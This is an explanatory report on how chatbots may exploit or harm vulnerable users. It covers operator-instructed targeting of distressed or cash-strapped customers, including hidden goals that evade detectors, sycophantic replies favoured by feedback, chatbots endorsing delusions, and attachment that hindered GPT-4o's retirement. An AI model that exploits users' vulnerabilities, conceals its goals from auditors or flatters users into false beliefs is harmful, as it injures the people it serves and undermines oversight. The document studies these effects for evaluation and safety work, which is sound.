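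Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than the overall baseline. Approval was well below the baseline when users had acted against their own values, probably because they often expressed regret. But it was above the baseline when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and people can't mark down a reply for harm they haven't noticed.

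These ratings make the training incentive in Williams and Carroll's experiments more plausible. A developer who rewarded thumbs up without any correction would tend to reward replies that confirm false beliefs. But each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more honest reply. People who want validation may give more thumbs up whatever the chatbot writes.

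The ratings also don't show that models target anyone. Training favors targeting only if some users reward harmful replies more than others do and the model can tell which users they are. If everyone rewarded flattery equally, training would produce a model that flattered everyone. To find an incentive for targeting, a developer would have to compare the ratings that vulnerable users and other users give to similar replies.

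Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a model that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies barely changed when they chose the top-scoring reply from larger samples. This kind of training therefore seems to encourage disempowering replies less than the raw ratings suggest, although the preference model didn't reliably discourage them either. The AI model that graded the replies was also inconsistent, so they caution that the true effect may be even smaller than the one they measured.

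A model is less likely to learn targeting from paid raters' feedback than from users' feedback. As Williams and Carroll point out, a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Training on each user's own preferences would remove that protection. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for such training but concedes that a model that understood a user's emotional vulnerabilities could exploit them. She proposes personalising things like tone and level of detail while keeping accuracy and safety rules the same for everyone. This separation may be hard to enforce, because a warmer tone can make someone more willing to believe a false claim.

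### When the operator sets the goal

Instructed targeting needs no special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested it on 15 models, each acting as a company's customer assistant. In one example, an airline passenger who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

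The study covered 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to see a doctor or buy insurance. The researchers first asked each model 20 times to choose between two options, without giving it a goal, and kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one of them. The other option became the operator's goal, so the instruction always went against what the model would otherwise advise.

They then wrote pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence. In one message the customer disclosed a vulnerability, and in the other stated the opposite, for example "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." The pairs covered four vulnerabilities (distress, financial strain, low knowledge and having nobody to talk to), and the operator's instruction had five versions, one of which had no goal. Each model replied twice to each combination, giving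 80 replies per decision. After excluding decisions on which a model had no clear preference, the researchers had 619,600 replies.

Two AI judges labelled each reply for whether it pushed the operator's goal and whether it exploited the customer's situation, meaning that it used the situation as a reason or as pressure to go along. A reply could also exploit the opposite situation, for example by arguing that a customer with plenty of money might as well buy the upgrade. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences:

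Targeting effect = (exploitation rate for vulnerable customers with the goal − their rate without it) − (exploitation rate for control customers with the goal − their rate without it)

Suppose, using invented rates, that the goal raises the rate from 3% to 20% for customers short of money and from 2% to 9% for the others. The targeting effect is then 17 − 7, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the other customers' increase removes the part that comes from the model selling harder to everybody.

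Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 of them used distress or financial strain to do it. In the nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 13.9% with no instruction to 54.1% with an open instruction. The table shows the targeting effects in percentage points, including those for an instruction to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser.

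| Disclosed situation | Open models, plain instruction | Closed models, plain instruction | Open models, hidden goal | Closed models, hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Financial strain | 10.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| Low knowledge | −3.4 | −6.8 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The models didn't exploit every weakness. They made less use of a user's low knowledge than of high knowledge, and under the plain instruction, it made no difference whether the user had anyone to consult. This is some evidence against the idea that a model with a goal will exploit any vulnerability it finds.

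The closed models differed greatly from one another, which their averages don't show. Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain. When its goal was to get an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off instead of going to hospital, it used the customer's anxiety as a reason to rest at home. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had a targeting effect of −6.7 points for financial strain. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the $120 seat selection it had been told to sell. GPT-6.1-sol, a more recent OpenAI model, pushed the goal in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

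Some of the effect for financial strain may reflect fair advice, since being short of money is a relevant reason to avoid an expense. In open models, the effect was larger when the goal was to get the customer to skip a protective step (12.7 points) than when it was to get them to buy something more expensive or faster (5.7 points), and a fair adviser might also mention the customer's budget when discussing whether to skip such a step. But the formula already subtracts how often a model used that argument when it had no goal, and some of the arguments were plainly harmful, as when one model told a waiter who was short of money to stop his antibiotics on the fourth of ten days.

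In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an apparently opposite pattern. They gave 23 models a mild instruction to favour sponsoring airlines, whose flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose circumstances suggested wealth and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues counted recommendations, while Jiang and colleagues counted arguments. A model might recommend the expensive option to fewer poor customers but still use their poverty as an argument when it does recommend it.

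The sponsorship research also shows how uniform behaviour can harm people unequally. When Wu and colleagues tested a sponsor that offered predatory loans, GPT-5.1 recommended the loan 71% of the time. Even if it did so at the same rate for everyone who asked, most of those asking would be people who needed money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment on 12 models and tested four short additions to the user's request. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. Users who don't think to add it get the sponsored advice, and a distressed person may be less likely to think of it.

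Jiang and colleagues measured what models wrote but not whether anyone followed the advice. They cite a trial by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which advisers with a hidden objective multiplied people's odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, so such advice can work. But nobody knows whether an argument built on a customer's distress works better than an ordinary sales pitch. Jiang and colleagues also used synthetic messages and conversations of one exchange, so they did not test the long conversations in which most of the worrying chatbot cases developed.

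### Recognising exploitation from the conversation

An outside auditor, such as a consumer protection agency, usually sees the conversation but not the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to recognise exploitation from the text, using replies the open models gave under the plain instruction. The best detector could tell an exploitative push from an ordinary one 79% of the time from the reply alone, and 83% of the time when it also had the customer's message. General-purpose AI models without this training were right at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

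The detectors did worst on replies to vulnerable customers, where detection matters most. On the open models' replies, the best detector missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% of those aimed at control customers. A sympathetic reply to someone in distress also mentions the distress, so it can look much like an exploitative one. The detectors also did worse when the customer's vulnerability was missing from the training data.

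False positives would also be a problem. In a more realistic mix, in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, one detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in six would be correct.

When the operator told the model to hide its goal, the detectors could still recognise the exploitation but did little better than chance at telling whether it came from the operator's instruction or from the model itself. Two human annotators got 56% and 66% of such cases right. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction, including hidden ones, helped a lot, but an auditor can't know every style in advance. An auditor who can't see the operator's instructions might be able to show that an assistant exploited a customer, but not whether the operator told it to.

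### What a tester should compare

The measure that Jiang and colleagues use can't detect learned targeting. It subtracts any difference between vulnerable and other customers that exists without a goal. If training had taught a model to exploit anxious people equally with and without instructions, its targeting effect would be zero. To find learned targeting, a tester should examine replies written without any operator's goal and compare the model before and after its feedback training:

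Learned targeting = (change in the rate of harmful replies to vulnerable users) − (change in the rate of harmful replies to other users)

The comparison has to count harmful replies, not just different ones. A good assistant should respond differently to someone in distress, for example by suggesting that they sleep on a big decision. GPT-5.4-mini treated customers who were short of money differently, but to their advantage.

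Choosing which users to compare is harder. An outside tester can vary obvious things such as distress, money and loneliness, but is unlikely to think of a nurse's lucky red stethoscope cover, one of the clues in the favourite-colour experiment. A developer can instead group users by the feedback they gave and check whether those who rewarded harmful replies now get more of them. The test conversations should also last several exchanges. When the clues were subtle, Williams and Carroll's model distinguished users poorly after one exchange but well after two.

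A result near zero would count against targeting only if the test were precise enough to rule out an effect worth worrying about. If about 10% of replies are harmful, a test with 100 replies in each of the four groups (vulnerable and other users, before and after training) has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a result of zero would be weak evidence against targeting. With 3,500 replies in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points. Repeated replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so a real test would need more replies than this.

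Suppose a model passed such a test with many different clues and in long conversations, but vulnerable users still fared worse than others. The more likely explanation would then be that the model treats everyone the same way but this affects vulnerable users worse, and researchers would have to measure what happens to its users.

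## Testing for effects that averages hide

Randomised trials, which assign people to chatbots at random, are the most direct way to measure how chatbots affect users. Gausen calls them the gold standard for measuring AI influence, because automated tests show what a model writes but not how people respond. The UK AI Security Institute has run trials with almost 100,000 people, but their main results are averages, which could hide an effect on a susceptible minority.

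### What the large trials found

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, the larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

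The researchers also tested personalisation. They gave some models the participant's first rating and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. Personalisation should have helped much more if those facts revealed which arguments work on whom. But the facts didn't include loneliness, paranoia or lack of sleep, so the small gain is weak evidence about a model that exploits such vulnerabilities.

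Akbulut and colleagues measured actions as well as beliefs. A third of their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in half of these conversations, an instruction to use manipulative tactics. On public policy, the AI changed more minds than the cards and got more people to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. On investments, it changed beliefs and got more people to stake their own bonus. On dietary supplements, it had no significant effect on actions and a mixed effect on beliefs.

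In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two groups of participants changed their beliefs and acted at similar rates. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change someone's belief, perhaps because the model used guilt when people resisted. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects. A tactic that fails with most people could still work very well on a few.

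Three newer trials from the AI Security Institute cover actions, expert persuaders and longer use. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions, although with so few versions the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

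The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among those who did. A trial that measures only opinions could therefore miss the people most likely to act.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The third trial, which studied attachment to chatbots over a month, is discussed below because it went beyond averages.

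### How many people a trial would need

Suppose that 0.07% of the people in the 76,977-person study were highly susceptible. That is OpenAI's signal rate for possible psychosis or mania, used here only as an example of a small share. It would mean 54 people. If each of them moved by 80 points and nobody else moved at all, the average would move by:

54 × 80 / 76,977 = 0.056 points

Even a study of this size couldn't detect a change of 0.056 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from personalisation ran from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so its margin of error was almost four times as large as that change. Ordinary participants also moved by around 10 points, so nobody could tell from an average of 10.06 that 54 people had changed their minds almost completely.

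A trial could look for rare cases instead of measuring an average, but it would need enough people to include some. If a share *p* of people are cases, a trial of *n* people has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including none. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 0.07%, a trial needs about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

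The rule also limits how reassuring a trial with no cases can be. About 6,700 participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues talked to the AI. Even if researchers had checked all of them for some serious harm and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3/6,700, or about 0.045%. Among 800 million users, that would be about 360,000 people.

A single case doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, so researchers have to compare rates between groups. This formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

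People per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate in one group and p₂ the rate in the other.

| Rate in the comparison group | Rate in the chatbot group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.105% | 112,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.077% | 2.4 million |

To detect a doubling, a trial would need 68,000 people in total, somewhat fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their study of 707 issues. But their participants had short political conversations, and a trial of ordinary chatbot use would have to last much longer. If each person talked to a chatbot for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and received £12 an hour, the payments would total about £2.7 million. A large AI company or a government could afford that. Detecting a 10% rise would cost about 70 times as much.

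### Whether different people respond alike

Earlier research on persuasion gives good reason to doubt that a hidden minority of people is very receptive. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has found that persuasive messages tend to move different groups by similar amounts. In a 2020 paper in *Science Advances*, he, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck analysed 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and found that the advertisements had small effects regardless of who sent or saw them.

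Some results from AI trials look similar. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping subgroups by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. This evidence is indirect because it concerns AI's lead over humans, not the size of AI's own effect. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.060 standard deviations among participants who trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

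Coppock's finding is strong evidence against a fairly large, easily recognised receptive group. If 5% of people moved by 80 points and most of them were, say, young and trusting, the average for young and trusting people would stand out. The finding is much weaker evidence against a rare group. If all 54 susceptible people in the earlier example belonged to a subgroup containing a tenth of the participants, they would raise its average by only 0.56 points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. In a subgroup of 540, they would raise the average by 8 points, but researchers would find that subgroup only if they had measured the trait that defines it.

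Political messages, such as a television advertisement or a nine-minute chat about taxes, are also very different from the conversations behind the worrying cases, such as months of talking to a chatbot every night about a dead brother. Even the trial by Velez and colleagues involved little exposure. Their chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. The estimated effect on people to whom it did argue its side was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall average but still small.

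These replies show that trials of political persuasion can't rule out rare, extreme responders, but Coppock's critics would be wrong to treat that gap in the evidence as support for their view. The reasons to suspect that such people exist come from clinical records and chat logs.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Researchers don't have to guess which trait makes people susceptible. They can instead compare how widely outcomes vary in each group. If a chatbot moved everybody by the same amount, ratings in its group would be higher than in the control group but no more spread out. If it moved a few people a great deal, they would usually be more spread out. In terms of variance, a standard measure of spread:

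Variance with the chatbot = variance without it + variance of the effects + 2 × covariance of the effects with the ratings people would have given without it

The last term is zero if the effect on a person is unrelated to the rating they would have given anyway. In that case, if 0.07% of people move by 80 points and nobody else moves, the variance rises by about 4.5. With an assumed standard deviation of 30 points, the variance would rise from 900 to about 904.5. In two groups of 38,500 people each, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9, so this test would miss the susceptible minority too.

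Counting extreme changes works better. Suppose that 0.1% of the control group, or about 39 people, change their rating by at least 60 points, perhaps because they misread the question. The chatbot group would have about 65 such people, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers would first have to allow for the ordinary effect of the conversation, because moving everybody by 10 points also pushes some people over the threshold. But any large trial that recorded ratings before and after the conversation could provide this count.

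Neither comparison can identify which people the chatbot affected, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. A similar spread also doesn't prove that everyone responded alike. Suppose half the participants would have given a rating of 40 without the chatbot and the other half 60, and the chatbot moved the first half to 60 and the second half to 40. Everyone would have moved by 20 points, but the average and the spread would have stayed the same.

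The rating scale also limits which effects a study can detect. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can't rise by 80 points, and a rating of a tax policy can't show that a participant has started to believe their neighbours are spies.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a different method to look beyond averages in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less friendly and personal, then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Versions that sought a relationship had no detectable average effect on emotional health compared with versions that avoided one.

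The researchers then looked at how each participant changed over the month. They found that 23.0% felt sadder about ending conversations even as they enjoyed them less, which the researchers considered signs of dependency. That share doesn't mean much by itself. About 68% of participants became sadder and 41% enjoyed the conversations less, so 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated.

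The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. When they also discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11. This suggests that a chatbot can put more people in a worrying category without changing average wellbeing, but it doesn't prove that there is a susceptible minority, because a small change in everyone would also push some people into that category.

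### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can test how chatbots respond to delusions without endangering anyone by having a script or another AI model play the user. Elaine Shen and colleagues did a simple version of this in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, and paired each with a similar message without psychotic content. In August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them.

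Their main results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an inappropriate reply to a psychotic message with the odds for an ordinary one. An odds ratio of 43 doesn't mean that an inappropriate reply is 43 times as likely, so the last column of the table converts the ratios into percentages, on the assumption that 10% of the replies to ordinary messages were inappropriate.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Inappropriate replies to psychotic messages, under the assumption |
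|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o (paid) | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 | 61% |
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 | 83% |

The intervals overlap, so the order of the three is not certain, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. All three did much worse on psychotic messages than on ordinary ones.

Shen and colleagues tested only single messages. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used a long conversation with a simulated user who believed reality was a computer simulation. They tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro showed the highest risk, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. All the tests used the same conversation, so the ranking might differ for a user who feared being poisoned.

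Other researchers have varied the user more. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each, and in half of them the user expresses the delusion only indirectly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that the chatbots reinforced delusions more readily in these indirect cases. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis that the review found, *The Psychogenic Machine* was the only one that wasn't purely conceptual.

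*Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulates each user twice, once with a delusion and once without, at the same level of distress, so that researchers can separate the effects of the delusion from those of the distress. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) adds users in the early stages of psychosis, whom previous tests had left out.

The main weakness of all these tests is that simulated users have no beliefs to change. The tests can show that a model agrees with a delusion, but not whether a real person would then believe it more strongly or act on it. Simulated users also talk differently from real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by modelling them on people's Reddit posts, which it used because the same people's real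 chatbot conversations were unavailable.

### Chat logs from consenting users

*DelusionEval* instead uses 589 excerpts from real conversations between chatbots and 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Each model is given the conversation up to a certain message and writes the next reply. The table shows how often the replies contained one of four behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing the user's delusion.

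| Model | Replies with delusion-linked behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |

The original replies make newer models look better than they are, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet its rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3% when the researchers tested it again. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 mostly with the 50.3% rate, and the improvement is still large. A model with a low rate can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B seldom encouraged delusions, but when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts, only 5.0% of its replies discouraged those thoughts, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

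When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They couldn't reliably remove personal details from so much text, so the public version contains only excerpts of up to 20 messages. Outside testers who use it may therefore underestimate the danger. On the other hand, a replayed conversation follows its original course, even though a better model might have steered it somewhere safer much earlier.

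The excerpts come from the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, so they also leave out unaffected people. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that collect chat logs from the start and follow patients over time. Researchers could do the same with a random sample of heavy users who agree to share their logs before anyone knows which of them will develop problems. By the rule of three, they would need thousands of volunteers to be likely to see even one rare case, and people who are becoming paranoid may be the first to stop sharing.

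### Watching what happens after a release

Developers often give a new model to some users before others. If they choose those users at random, the release is a very large randomised trial. Suppose each group has 10 million users and 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is about 7,000 people per group, enough to give the developer a good chance of detecting a rise of only 5% in that number. The developer could repeat the comparison for each new model with little extra work.

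But users often aren't randomly assigned to models. In Shen and colleagues' study, for example, paying ChatGPT customers had different models from free users. JAMA Network, summarising the study, points out that people at risk of psychosis may be more common among the poor. If there were more cases of psychosis among free users, the cause could be the model or poverty.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing how much the rate changes in each group when a new model arrives. This removes lasting differences between the groups, but it fails if something else changes for only one of them. The gap between releases may also be too short, since it may be a few weeks while a delusion may take months to develop. The hospital records that Bergson and colleagues studied included no group of similar patients who couldn't get GPT-4o, so there is no comparison for the rise in cases after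 its release.

Drug regulators face a similar problem. A trial of a few thousand patients can easily miss a rare side effect, so regulators collect reports from doctors and patients after a medicine goes on sale. In 1999, the manufacturer of RotaShield, an infant vaccine, withdrew it after reports of a rare bowel obstruction. Researchers later estimated that it caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

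A similar system for chatbots could collect reports from users, relatives and clinicians. Nobody would know how many cases went unreported, so the reports couldn't provide a rate. But analysts could compare the mix of reports for different models. If 100 of 500 reports about one model concerned delusions (20%), compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about all the others (5%), the ratio would be 4, and someone should investigate. (These numbers are invented.)

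Such a ratio can mislead, since a single news story linking one model to delusions could prompt many people to report delusions involving that model. Reports would also be harder to interpret for chatbots than for vaccines. An infant receives a vaccine on a known date, so a bowel obstruction soon afterwards stands out, whereas someone who becomes psychotic may have used three chatbots every day for a year. Incident reports are therefore most useful for detecting a new kind of harm or a sudden change in one model, and least useful for estimating how many cases a model caused.

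### Enrolling vulnerable people

The most useful participants for a trial are also the hardest to enrol ethically. Helen King of Google DeepMind writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) that the company is exploring how to test situations where users may be more susceptible, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

Even a carefully supervised trial of the general population involves some risk. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and monitored participants throughout. If two fifths of their 2,028 participants talked to a relationship-seeking version, their estimate implies that about 35 showed signs of dependency who wouldn't have done so with a relationship-avoiding one. Most of those effects were probably mild, but the same trial might have harmed people more if they were already isolated or unwell.

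Excluding vulnerable people from a trial spares them its risks, but many of them already use the chatbot being tested. This is a strong argument for including them in trials that compare their current chatbot with a more cautious one, since joining shouldn't leave anyone worse off than not joining. Consent is still difficult, because someone who is becoming manic may agree to almost anything. Participants could consent while they are well and name a relative or doctor who can withdraw them later. An independent committee could stop the trial if one group did clearly worse.

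Researchers who see a participant deteriorating also have to step in, which prevents some of the harm they set out to measure. They could instead measure early warning signs, such as lost sleep or growing certainty about a strange belief. These are more common than psychosis, so the trial could be smaller. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, for example, would take only about 680 people per group. But an early sign is useful only if it predicts serious harm, and checking that would take a much larger study.

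## Working out what a small influenced group could do

If researchers found a susceptible minority, the danger it posed would depend on how many people a given harm requires. One person is enough for a suicide or a murder, but reversing a national election takes hundreds of thousands. The table sorts four kinds of harm by the number of people required and compares those numbers with the 560,000 ChatGPT users a week who, by OpenAI's 2025 estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate is only a stand-in for the size of the susceptible minority, which nobody has measured.

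| Harm | People needed | Do they have to be particular people? | Could 560,000 random users be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, or violence by one person | 1 | No | Yes |
| Misuse of special access, for example to restricted computer systems | 1 or a few | Yes | Depends on how rare the access is |
| A campaign that presses a company or spreads an idea | Thousands | No | Yes, if enough of them act at the same time |
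| Reversing a one-point margin among 150 million voters | 750,000 | Yes, voters in that election | No |

When people do harm individually, a group half the size does half the harm. But an election has a threshold, so if reversing the result takes 750,000 switched votes, switching 700,000 doesn't change who wins.

### Acts that need only one person

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail is the best documented because a court examined it in detail. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen, and he later pleaded guilty. During the previous three weeks he had confided in "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

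In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail conceived the plan early in 2021, before he became psychotic, and bought the crossbow in November. He joined Replika on 2 December, so its chatbot, Sarai, could not have been the source of the plan. When he asked Sarai whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. It reassured him about acting sooner than planned and agreed that they would be united in death. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that Chail remembered this in the castle grounds and gave up.

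One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement from the chatbot, Sarai. Chail told the psychiatrist that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. The chatbot may therefore have made the attempt more likely and then helped to end it. Chail received a nine-year sentence, which he began in a secure hospital.

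Much less is certain about Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida whose father sued Google in March 2026. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the suit alleges Google's chatbot Gemini sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. He allegedly went there armed, to intercept a truck that never appeared, and killed himself a few days later. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds the allegation that Gemini had convinced him he was chosen to free it from captivity.

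In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that it told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a chatbot's outputs are not a suitable target for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Its reply in July also invoked the right to free speech (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that a claim would fail even if the alleged facts were true, so these filings don't settle what Gemini wrote or what effect it had.

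The same law firm is suing OpenAI over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother in 2025. O'Brien reports the allegation, still unproven, that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

If the allegations are true, a chatbot that goes along with whatever each person already fears or hopes would be enough to cause these harms. It would not need a goal of its own, and users would not need to coordinate. The claim that a susceptible few matter more is therefore strongest for individual acts, though the harm each act does varies enormously. Nobody else died in the Gavalas case, but the family's lawyer argues that such missions risk mass casualties.

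### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A successful campaign doesn't need to be large. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, who protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) counted 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts in the nine days around the change. OpenAI brought the model back within days. People also complained elsewhere and in other languages, so this doesn't show that 381 people were enough, but the visible campaign was very small compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

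Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and counted 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. They came from 6,270 accounts and had 58 million views. Posting peaked around 13 February, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. The company had reversed the first retirement after a smaller wave of protest, but it didn't reverse this one.

The cost of giving in may explain the difference. OpenAI (2026) said that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to switch and preferred its warmth. By January 2026 it had built more of that warmth into newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of 800 million users, it is 800,000 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them posted under the hashtag. If only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, the share among them was higher.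 Assuming that 5% of users paid, it was 2%.

It isn't clear that GPT-4o manipulated anyone into defending it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. That would make attachment a safety problem, because developers need to be able to withdraw a faulty model, and this is harder when people love it, even if the model has no goal of self-preservation.

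Many of the campaigners had other reasons, however. Yiwen Wu used an AI model to classify the posts that gave a reason, and found that 37% were about trust or a relationship with GPT-4o, 29% about users' rights and 28% about the lack of an equivalent alternative. (A post could have two reasons.) Lai found signs of attachment in 27% of the early posts and of dependence on the model for work in 13%. Customers also defend products that can't talk to them. Coca-Cola, for example, brought back its original recipe in 1985 after less than three months of complaints. A post that calls GPT-4o irreplaceable could therefore come from someone the model had manipulated or from a satisfied customer.

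The campaigners helped to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. In the chat logs of delusional users that Moore and colleagues studied, GPT-4o produced most of the replies that could be traced to a specific model. A small group of attached users can therefore prolong a risk to other people without meaning any harm.

Spreading an idea might take even fewer people. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes some users who posted messages from their chatbots that seemed intended for the training data of future models. If this worked, a few thousand people could influence models that hundreds of millions use. Nobody has shown that it works, and developers filter their training data.

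### Elections

In an election with 150 million voters, a margin of one percentage point is 1.5 million votes. Each voter who switches from the leading candidate to the runner-up narrows the margin by two votes, so reversing the result takes just over 750,000 switches. If 0.07% of the voters were susceptible, that would be 105,000 people. Even if all of them switched this way, they could only reverse a margin smaller than 0.14 points.

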